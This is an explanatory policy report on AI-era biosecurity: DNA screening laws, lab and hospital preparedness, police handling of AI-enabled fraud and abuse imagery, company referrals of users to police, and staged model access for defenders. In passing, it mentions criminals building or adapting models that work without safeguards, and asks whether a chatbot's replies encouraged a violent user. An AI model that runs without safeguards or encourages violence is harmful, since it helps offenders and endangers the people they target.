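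*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes how the policy is enforced. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers and screening systems to see what they miss.

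Whether 340 days is quick enough is hard to say, because nobody has measured the preparation window for biology.

### Buyers outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI points out that a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

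The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026 as S. 3741. Suppliers would have to screen for listed sequences and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. A shared system would help them detect orders split among several companies without exposing customers' confidential information. Inspectors would audit suppliers and test them at random.

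A supplier that failed a test would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, the Attorney General could sue, and a court could order the supplier to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. The bill as introduced does not explicitly require suppliers to keep records for a fixed period or to report suspicious customers to the police. The November policy includes both duties, and the Commerce Department might add them when it writes the bill's rules.

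Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse unless they are enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. It also wants the law to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers.

Mehta and Hopkins describe similar efforts elsewhere:

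| Rule | Who would have to screen | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, November 2026 | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded life scientists | Buyers risk their funding; full effect in October 2027 |
| US bill S. 3741 | All suppliers of DNA and synthesis machines to people in the US | Damages of up to $750,000; not yet law |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Penalties of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue; proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
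| UK guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, with details for the regulator to settle | Stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

The EU proposal has the strongest penalties for large firms, because 5% of annual revenue exceeds $750,000 for any company with revenue above $15 million.

American rules matter abroad because Americans buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for access to this market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. That seems optimistic unless the rules apply to all of a supplier's orders, because a foreign company could otherwise screen only what it ships to America.

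### Rival AI companies ask another industry to act

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed an open letter asking American legislators to require screening of DNA orders and of the machines that make DNA, along with record keeping. The signatories urged Congress to act in its current session and suggested that states consider rules too. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organised the letter with another think tank, the Institute for Progress, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the text and the signatories.

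The letter describes the evidence about present-day threats as "genuinely mixed", which fits the trials of AI help in biology. It says that people can support screening whatever their view of AI. Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of restricting models, also signed it.

The developers' request makes sense for a shared threat, because a check on DNA orders works whichever of their models a customer has used. It also places no burden on the AI companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, notes that the companies' own technology helped create the threat, yet the letter contains no promise about their models. The November policy divides responsibility in the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), it makes suppliers and their customers responsible for compliance,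 but not necessarily AI developers.

Still, some of the companies that would pay for screening support it. The chief executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and Twist's head of biosecurity also chairs the suppliers' consortium. Companies that already screen would gain from a law that imposes the same cost on cheaper rivals. Small suppliers have more to lose, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the largest firms. Publicly available standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce that danger. In June, Anthropic also proposed duties for its own industry, including tests for catastrophic risks and accountability to a government agency.

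### Where screening falls short

Even supporters of the November policy expect it to leave gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who signed the June letter, told Science that the policy will make misuse harder but that some of its key wording is vague. He also regrets that it binds only federally funded researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford, another signatory, said that moving from voluntary to verified screening is real progress. But he doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work in so little time, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

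Underfunding NIST could slow research as well as weaken enforcement. If NIST has verified only a few screening systems by October 2027, grantees will have few approved suppliers and may wait longer for ordinary DNA. Even a week's delay could matter a great deal to a team developing a test during an outbreak, though it rarely affects a planned experiment much. S. 3741 would allow quicker review for universities and other institutions with a good record, and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. A new biotech company with no record would benefit less from the quicker review.

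The policy also does little about benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the new requirements apply to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require them to. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. Sentinel Bio considers secure machines necessary for its strategy to succeed.

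Gronvall's broader objection is that people can obtain or modify dangerous organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Screening at DNA suppliers therefore has to work alongside controls on live pathogens and on the laboratories that hold them. Screening systems also need constant maintenance. Developers have had to update the software for AI-designed sequences, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that checks relying on fixed lists will become less reliable over time.

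Sentinel's targets for 2030 are one guide to good screening. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate users to buy, and outsiders to be unable to tell which suppliers might let a bad order through. That last aim conflicts somewhat with a public list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need. The conflict would disappear if every supplier had to screen, which is another argument for a law that covers the whole market.

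Monrad and colleagues admit that technical change might make screening less useful than they had hoped, and say they would then move their effort elsewhere. For now, the case for screening is good because the checks are well understood, the largest suppliers already run them, and even an attacker who gets past them has to take an extra risk of leaving a record.

### Contract and automated laboratories

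A customer can also pay someone else to do the experiment. Contract research organisations carry out laboratory work for clients, and automated or "cloud" laboratories let clients send instructions over the internet for robots to follow. Both help small companies that can't afford their own equipment. They also matter more as AI improves, because they can supply the practical skill that beginners in the laboratory trial lacked. A client with a good plan from a chatbot might not need to learn the bench work.

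These laboratories should therefore check clients as carefully as a DNA supplier does, and review the whole experiment, because a client can have a worrying plan for a harmless sequence. A sensible procedure would be to verify the client's identity and employer, ask what the work is for, and have a biologist approve any project that involves a pathogen or toxin before a robot starts. Routine jobs for known clients could go through automatically. The laboratory should log what it ran and for whom, and staff should know whom to tell if a client's answers don't make sense.

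The laboratory also has to do this because a DNA supplier may know only the organisation that placed the order. The US health department's guidance, introduced in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that customers, suppliers and resellers verify everyone who receives DNA containing a sequence of concern and record the transfer. Such guidance is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no single law on laboratory safety and security. Legal penalties exist mainly under a programme that covers listed pathogens and toxins.

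Work on this chokepoint is at an early stage. In November, Sentinel announced a programme that will start with contract and automated laboratories, live pathogens, and plasmids (small rings of DNA that laboratories copy and share). Sentinel also wants better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. A co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab signed the June letter, but the letter covers DNA orders and machines, not laboratory services.

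### University biosafety officers

At a university, most of the new duties will fall to the biosafety officer, who oversees the safe handling of organisms and genetic material. Esvelt expects the November policy to give these officers much more work. They should start by finding out who buys DNA, from which suppliers and with whose money, and by listing the university's benchtop synthesizers, including old, unregistered ones. Each machine needs a named person who decides who may use it.

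The simplest purchasing rule is to use approved suppliers for everything, including privately funded work. Many laboratories have several sources of money, and a researcher could easily charge an order to the wrong account. Since one mistake can count against the whole university, a single rule is safer than having each scientist work out which orders the policy covers. It would also extend screening to research that government grant conditions don't cover. However, a laboratory might lose access to a specialist supplier that hasn't sought approval, so the officer needs a quick way to handle such cases.

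Biosafety officers also have to deal with a second new policy, the rules on high-risk life sciences research that the White House issued in July 2026. The rules apply when scientists plan to create or modify an organism in a way that counts as "dangerous gain of function", including when the design came from a computer. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. An officer therefore needs to speak to a computational team before it moves a design to the bench, rather than waiting for the first order.

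The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that a single independent board will review such research for all federal agencies. It also reports that work the National Institutes of Health had flagged under a pause in June 2025 was to stay suspended until agencies had finished their guidance and review arrangements, more than a year later. Some of that work may deserve to stop permanently, but slow oversight has also delayed the rest by a year.

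Officers shouldn't treat every scientist who uses AI as a suspect. The Congressional Research Service stresses that when Anthropic disclosed in September that scientists had used Claude in worrying ways, it didn't claim that any of them meant harm. A short conversation about a planned experiment will often settle the question. It will go better if researchers already know the officer and can raise a concern about a colleague without starting a formal complaint.

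### Health services

Health services can reduce the harm from an outbreak that no supplier or laboratory prevented, including a natural one. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness for this reason, and calls DNA screening only one measure among many. Preparedness may also deter attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposals on the idea that an attack is less attractive if the country can contain it.

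Early detection matters because infections can multiply quickly. Suppose ten people catch a new disease and cases double every four days. After 40 days there are about 10,240 cases. If doctors notice the outbreak 12 days sooner, they have 1,280 people to isolate and treat, an eighth as many.

Hospitals can gain some of those days by making it easy for doctors to report several patients with the same unexplained illness. Public health laboratories can also test sewage, which sometimes reveals an infection before many people seek care. Most such tests look for particular germs. Broader genetic sequencing reads whatever is in a sample, so it can detect unexpected ones, but it costs more and needs experts to interpret the results. Someone must also have the authority to act on a warning that may prove false. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues examine where American monitoring failed during the COVID-19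 pandemic.

Protective equipment is useful from the first day, before anyone has identified the germ, but hospitals need a lot of it. A hospital with 1,000 staff on duty each day, each using three disposable respirators, needs 270,000 of them for 90 days. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters need far less storage space and a stock of them lasts longer, but staff have to clean them and practise wearing them. Either kind protects poorly if it doesn't fit, so the hospital should check the fit for each staff member in advance.

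Hospitals depend on equipment, isolation and treatment until a vaccine arrives. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully trialled vaccine nearly eleven months later, in early December. Companies had designed candidates within weeks, and most of the remaining time went on trials and production. Governments can shorten this delay by paying for research on whole families of viruses, agreeing trial plans in advance and keeping factories ready between emergencies, but they can't eliminate it.

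A hospital therefore needs a plan for the first suspected case and for a surge of patients. Reception staff should know when to isolate someone before a diagnosis. Managers need to know which wards they can convert, how much oxygen the building can deliver and how to keep the hospital running when a fifth of the nurses are ill. Rehearsals reveal problems that are easy to miss in a written plan, such as an isolation room being used for storage.

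Preparedness is expensive to maintain, and governments tend to cut it between outbreaks. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August that the US government was reviving biosecurity work after deep cuts to the departments responsible. Mehta and Hopkins also blame staff and budget cuts for stalled biosecurity policy at the health department. A government can restore a budget in a year but may take much longer to replace experienced people. A hospital with little to spend should probably begin by fitting respirators and practising isolation, since its staff will need both in the next bad flu season.

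## What should police do about crime committed with AI?

Police should treat AI mainly as a tool that makes familiar crimes easier to commit and more convincing. They should concentrate on steps that criminals can't easily avoid, such as moving stolen money or buying ingredients for explosives. Investigators also need to know how to find and read chat records, which have become useful evidence. AI companies now warn police about some dangerous users, and this has led to arrests, but if they passed on every alarm, they would overwhelm police with false ones.

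### Fraud and extortion

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count complaints involving AI separately. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports just over a million complaints in total that year, with losses of nearly $21 billion, so AI featured in about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

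The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. About 70% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to take large sums with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a criminal can steal.

iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Someone who falls for a good imitation of a relative's voice may never learn that the voice was fake. Other victims probably blame AI for scam calls that didn't use it, so the total is best read as a count of suspected cases.

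Cloned voices and faces mostly make existing scams more convincing. A caller who sounds like a daughter in trouble, or a video of a famous investor, makes a victim less likely to stop and check. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of internet crime, describes criminals using AI to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers. Fraud centres also use automated voices to call people in bulk and pick out promising targets, so that human fraudsters spend time only on them. This could matter more than realistic fakes, because it removes a limit on how many people a gang can approach.

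Banning these users from one company's model has limited effect. In August, OpenAI closed accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, which had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* acknowledges that offenders may use different companies' models at different points in their work. Europol also finds that criminals have built or adapted models to work without safeguards and are selling them on the dark web.

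The gangs have more trouble replacing their physical equipment. In October 2025, police arrested a Latvian group that ran 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many phone cards and can send calls and messages in bulk. The group's customers had used its 40,000 cards to create more than 49 million online accounts. Somebody has to buy such cards in bulk and carry them to the machines, and Europol points out that police can intercept this supply chain.

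Sexual extortion of children is growing quickly. An offender obtains an intimate picture and threatens to send it to the child's family or friends unless the child pays or sends more pictures. The American clearing house for such reports, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), received 13,842 reports of financial sextortion in the first half of 2024 and 23,593 in the first half of 2025. Europol doesn't attribute this rise to AI, and many cases start with a real picture that the child took. AI puts more children at risk, because an offender can now make an ordinary holiday photograph look intimate and threaten a child who never sent anything.

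Europol warns that the demands often continue after the victim has paid. Local police can probably help most by making sure that children and parents know this, keep the messages and report the threat early. Europol's Help4U website gives children this kind of advice in 14 European countries.

### Child sexual abuse images

Detectives who find abuse images try to identify the child, who may still be in danger. AI-generated images make this harder, since an image may show no real child or may be an altered picture of a real one. Searching for children who don't exist leaves detectives less time to find those who do.

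Company safeguards give limited protection against AI-generated abuse images. Europol reports that offenders often make them on their own computers, with models trained on real abuse material. Police can still find the people who trade them. Danish police arrested a man who sold subscriptions to such images, and investigators from 19 countries then pursued his customers. By the end of 2025 they had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25.

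AI companies find a large amount of child abuse material on their own services. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, so this figure isn't a count of offenders. NCMEC reviews each report and sends it to the police, who decide which ones to investigate first. Police should put reports that suggest a child is being abused now ahead of those about images that have circulated for years. In November, OpenAI released a detection tool and announced support for police investigators in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

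### Two bombings and a chatbot

On 1 January 2025, a serving American soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people, and shot himself. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and related purchases. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him information already available online and warned him against illegal acts. If so, ChatGPT probably saved a trained soldier some searching without giving him a new ability.

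In May 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying him. Their complaint describes AI chat records in which the bomber asked about explosives. The public evidence doesn't show whether the answers contained anything he couldn't have found elsewhere.

The same complaint alleges that the second man sent the bomber about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient and paid for another 90. He died in custody before a trial could test this. Whatever the chatbot contributed, the plan required large amounts of a chemical that few private individuals need, and a seller could have noticed the purchases.

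These cases are too old to show what current models add. They do show that chat records can help reconstruct how someone planned an attack, even if the attacker is dead.

### What investigators need

Detectives who search a suspect's home already look for phones and computers. They now also need to find out which chatbots the suspect used and whether any of them ran on the suspect's own machine. The chat history can show when the suspect went from considering a crime to planning it, what they bought and whether anyone else took part. Every detective needs basic training and a specialist to call, but most forces don't need their own AI laboratory for this work.

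Detectives should be cautious about software that claims to detect fake voices and videos, because it misses some fakes, flags some genuine recordings, and has to keep up with developers of fakes who keep improving. Ordinary evidence is often better. If a father sends money after a call from someone who sounds like his daughter, the police will usually learn more from the phone company's records and the account that received the money than from an analysis of the recording.

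Companies don't keep chat records forever. Europol complains that data has often disappeared by the time investigators ask for it, and that requests to another country take too long. Under American law, police can send a company a preservation request, which obliges it to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. An investigator should send one on the first day, before knowing whether the chats matter.

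Police have only recently begun to request chatbot records in significant numbers. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 government requests for information other than the content of chats and 75 for content. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 and 146. OpenAI normally requires valid legal process, but its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) also allows it to release data in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It received ten emergency requests in late 2025 and released data in only one case. The police may have called things emergencies that weren't, or the company may have been too strict, and the figures alone don't show which. A force that prepares a standard form for real emergencies would at least remove one cause of refusal.

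The EU's e-evidence regulation, which applies from August 2026, should make it easier for European investigators to get data across borders. It lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. It covers services that store or process data for their users, which probably includes chatbots. Police forces will benefit only if they have staff who know how to use it.

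In fraud cases, the bank matters more than the AI company. Stolen money usually passes through several accounts within hours, so a victim who reports the theft the same day has a far better chance of recovering it. An FBI team asks banks to freeze such transfers, and in 2024 it stopped about two-thirds of the money it went after. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they contact the customer. These holds will also delay some honest people's house purchases and urgent payments abroad.

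Police can also warn scam victims before they lose more money. Deltaplex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025* describes Operation Level Up, in which the FBI identifies people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams and tells them. About three-quarters of those it contacted in the first year hadn't realised they were being defrauded. This approach works equally well whether or not the fraudster uses AI.

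Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, because criminals can move it across several networks without using a bank. But they depend on exchanges to turn it back into ordinary money and on services that hide its origin. European police seized more than €25 million when they shut down one such service, Cryptomixer, in November 2025.

### Reports of explosive ingredients

Since 2021, EU law has required shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of listed explosive ingredients within 24 hours. Members of the public need a licence to buy the most dangerous ones above set strengths, and some countries grant no licences. Sellers look for ordinary warning signs, such as a customer who can't explain what the product is for or who wants far more than a household would use. The United States relies mostly on voluntary reports, and Congress let the country's main programme for securing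 dangerous chemicals lapse in 2023.

A reporting duty places little burden on sellers, but it depends on police acting on the reports. Sellers may stop reporting if police repeatedly fail to respond. Most people who make unusual purchases are innocent, because farmers, gardeners and hobbyists use the same products. A sensible first response is to call or visit the buyer and ask about the purchase, which an honest buyer can explain in a few minutes.

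The duty has a gap if one person buys the material and passes it to another, as prosecutors alleged in the Palm Springs case, because the seller meets only the buyer. The seller could still have reported an unusual quantity, and sellers can make this check even when no AI company knows what the buyer has been asking.

| Police measure | Offender used a company's chatbot | Offender ran an open-weight model at home |
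|---|---|---|
| Request chat records from the developer | Works if the records still exist | Nothing to request |
| Search the offender's devices | Works | Works, and may be the only source of chats |
| Freeze a payment | Works | Works |
| Follow up a report from a chemical seller | Works | Works |
| Act on a warning from the AI company | Works if the company noticed and reported | No company sees the chats |

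A force with little money should therefore spend it first on fast contact with banks, device searches and reports from sellers. These also help against criminals who don't use AI, still the majority in the FBI's figures.

### Does the law need new offences?

Existing law is enough for most of these crimes. Stealing a pensioner's savings with a cloned voice is fraud, and demanding money not to publish a picture is extortion, whether or not the picture was made with AI. After a Florida man described to ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend, prosecutors charged him under existing laws with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone.

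Some American legislators want heavier sentences for fraud committed with AI. The case for this is weak, partly because prosecutors would have to prove that a recording was artificial, which adds work to a trial even though the victim's loss is the same either way. The risk of being caught also usually deters criminals more than the length of the sentence, and that risk depends on having enough investigators.

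The law has gaps where it depends on a real person appearing in an image. In 2002, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only seemed to show real children. The next year, Congress passed a narrower law that covers obscene images, and prosecutors have used it against AI-generated ones. But in 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing such images at home, and the government appealed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposes changes to American child protection law and draws on advice from NCMEC and two state attorneys general.

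Britain's government proposed in 2025 to make it a crime to possess or distribute an AI tool designed to make child abuse images. Police could then act against someone who shares such a tool before finding any images made with it. The definition must be narrow enough to exclude general image software, which has many lawful uses. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI.

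### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a British Columbia user's account for violent content. Staff reviewed it and banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life, according to police, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

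In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained that at the time of the ban, staff had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's test for telling the police. The decision not to tell them seems to have been contested. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that has sued OpenAI, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some of them wanted to call the police.

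The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. Even if the system had caught her, she could have opened an account with another developer, which would not have known about the ban.

O'Leary said that mental health and behavioural experts now help judge difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral (a report to the police about a user's conduct). The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive its automated system is. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account banned in June 2025.

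The letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen them before the shooting. It doesn't mention rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria. A company that loosens its criteria should recheck at least its recent bans involving violence, since there are far fewer of those than there are users.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports. Families of the victims have sued the company, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

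Canadian ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI didn't change its practices, and in June the government introduced Bill C-34. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. According to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), companies would need crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The bill's effect depends on details still to be settled, including when a protocol would involve the police.

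British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Legal experts quoted in the Bahraini newspaper البلاد's *كندا تسعى لتقييد روبوتات الدردشة بعد حادث إطلاق نار مميت في مدرسة* (2026) doubt that the bill will achieve much, because of gaps in its wording and the time it will take to put into effect.

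### When companies call the police

OpenAI set out its present policy in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained employee reads it in context. A small share of cases go on to a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is close to the old test, so the main change is in how staff apply it. OpenAI directs users who may harm only themselves to crisis services and doesn't report them to the police.

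OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company has not published how many led to an arrest, how many concerned harmless people or how the number compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of these figures.

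In October OpenAI also announced measures that don't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. But a person whose chat ends may continue on another service, where the OpenAI staff who had begun to worry can no longer see what they write.

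Anthropic's practice is less clear. The consultant Markus Brinsa reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that the company referred two users to the police within six weeks, one of whom had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Anthropic has published no threshold for such referrals. Two developers with equally capable models may therefore treat the same message differently, and users cannot know in advance what either would do.

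American law largely lets AI companies decide whether to report users. They must report child sexual abuse images they find. For threats of violence, the law lets them disclose a user's data in an emergency but doesn't generally require it. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, compares the problem with the Tarasoff case, in which California's highest court ruled in 1976 that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. The comparison is limited because a therapist has met the patient and can ask what they meant, while a reviewer at an AI company has only text written by a stranger.

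Referral worked well in the Florida case. For two months, the man had written to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, first about their separation and later about killing her. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the messages to the local sheriff's office in May 2026. Officers checked that the woman was safe and found that she had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

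A Brazilian case is harder to judge. OpenAI reported a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the report to Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held the farmer for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. Rijo reports that the farmer denies guilt, and that his lawyer objects that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

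The Florida officers also received only the user's side of the conversation. The model's replies could show that he was writing a story with its help, or that it had encouraged him. A company that refers a user should preserve the whole exchange, and the police should obtain it before anyone relies on the messages in court. The Florida police also had the woman's screenshots, so their case didn't rest only on the user's messages.

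### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous users are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A detector that catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 990 dangerous people. It would also flag about a million harmless ones, so only about one in 1,000 flagged users would be dangerous.

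If the company sent all these alarms to the police and each took four hours to check, the work would take about 2,500 officers a full year. They would spend nearly all their time questioning novelists, teenagers who had made a bad joke, and angry people who would never hurt anyone. Human review greatly reduces the problem, as the next table shows. The table assumes that a first reviewer keeps 90% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the harmless ones, and that a deeper investigation keeps 90% of the remaining dangerous cases and 5% of the remaining harmless ones.

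| Illustrative stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in a million |
| After the detector | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After the first reviewer | 891 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| After a deeper investigation | 802 | 500 | 6 in 10 |

At ten minutes per case, the first review would need about 100 full-time staff, which a large AI company can afford. The police would then receive about 1,300 referrals a year, compared with OpenAI's current rate of roughly 800. The two figures are similar by coincidence, because the first is based on assumed numbers. Nobody knows how many dangerous users there are or how accurate OpenAI's system is.

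Real reviewers would probably do worse than the table suggests. They read the same words that set off the detector, so a message that fooled it may well fool them too. Each stage also misses some dangerous people, and in this example the stages together miss 198 of the 1,000. If any of those 198 killed someone, the public might learn that the company had seen the warning and dismissed it.

Review also intrudes on privacy, because employees would read the private conversations of a million harmless people, many of whom had written about their worst moments. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and lets users appeal against a ban. But a person whose name goes to the police may never find out, and so can't correct a mistake. Police should record what they checked, delete the report if they find nothing, and not let an old referral count against someone later. They should treat a referral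 as a reason to make enquiries, not as proof of an offence.

### The case for a lower bar

People who want companies to report more have a good answer to the base-rate argument. The million false alarms come from scanning everyone, whereas staff had already read the Tumbler Ridge account's messages and found them serious enough for a ban. That account should be compared with others banned for violence after human review, and a much larger share of those users may be dangerous.

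The police may also know things that a company doesn't, such as whether a user owns guns, has a history of violence or is the subject of a neighbour's complaint. A message that looks vague to a company reviewer could therefore help a local officer recognise a threat. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some OpenAI employees were alarmed about threats that the company hadn't passed on.

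In the illustrative figures, if the company lowered its bar and referred everyone who passed the first review, the police would hear about 89 more dangerous people and 9,500 more harmless ones, or about 107 harmless people for each extra dangerous one. The added work would take only about 24 full-time officers worldwide. It is harder to decide whether finding one more potential killer justifies 107 unnecessary visits.

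A lower bar for reporting AI users to the police could put more of them at risk. Armed officers who expect a violent suspect sometimes hurt people, particularly people in a mental health crisis, and in some countries a police report about a person's private thoughts is dangerous in itself. Someone who thinks of a police visit as a polite conversation at the door may well support a lower bar without having these risks in mind. A lower bar could also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts at all, including people who might have sought help after a calm reply. Users who are serious about an attack could avoid being reported by switching to an open-weight model.

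A middle course would set a lower threshold for telling someone about a possible threat but keep a high one for sending armed police. A trained crisis team could make first contact in doubtful cases, and parents could be told when the case involves their teenager. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. Alerting parents wouldn't suit every case, because some families are part of the danger.

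The law professor Michael Geist (michaelgeist.ca, 2026) would start with openness instead of more reporting. He wants companies to publish their standards for referring users to the police and yearly totals of what they disclose, and wants governments to set uniform rules if those standards prove too strict. Totals alone wouldn't show whether the threshold for referral is right. To show that, companies and police would have to publish what happened after each kind of referral, including how many people turned out to be harmless. They would also have to publish how many users attacked someone after a company banned them but didn't report them.

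## Should defenders get the most capable models first?

Defenders should usually get the most capable models first, because a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners. This is the reasoning behind staged access, which means giving a model to vetted defenders before the public, or giving vetted users fewer restrictions. But the head start helps only if owners fix the flaws before attackers get a comparable model, and in 2026 flaws were fixed much more slowly than they were found.

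Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a company's software, the company can fix 30 a week, and attackers will have an equally good model in 20 weeks. By then the company will have fixed 600 flaws, leaving 400 open. A faster scan wouldn't change that, but doubling the repair staff would let the company fix all 1,000 in about 17 weeks.

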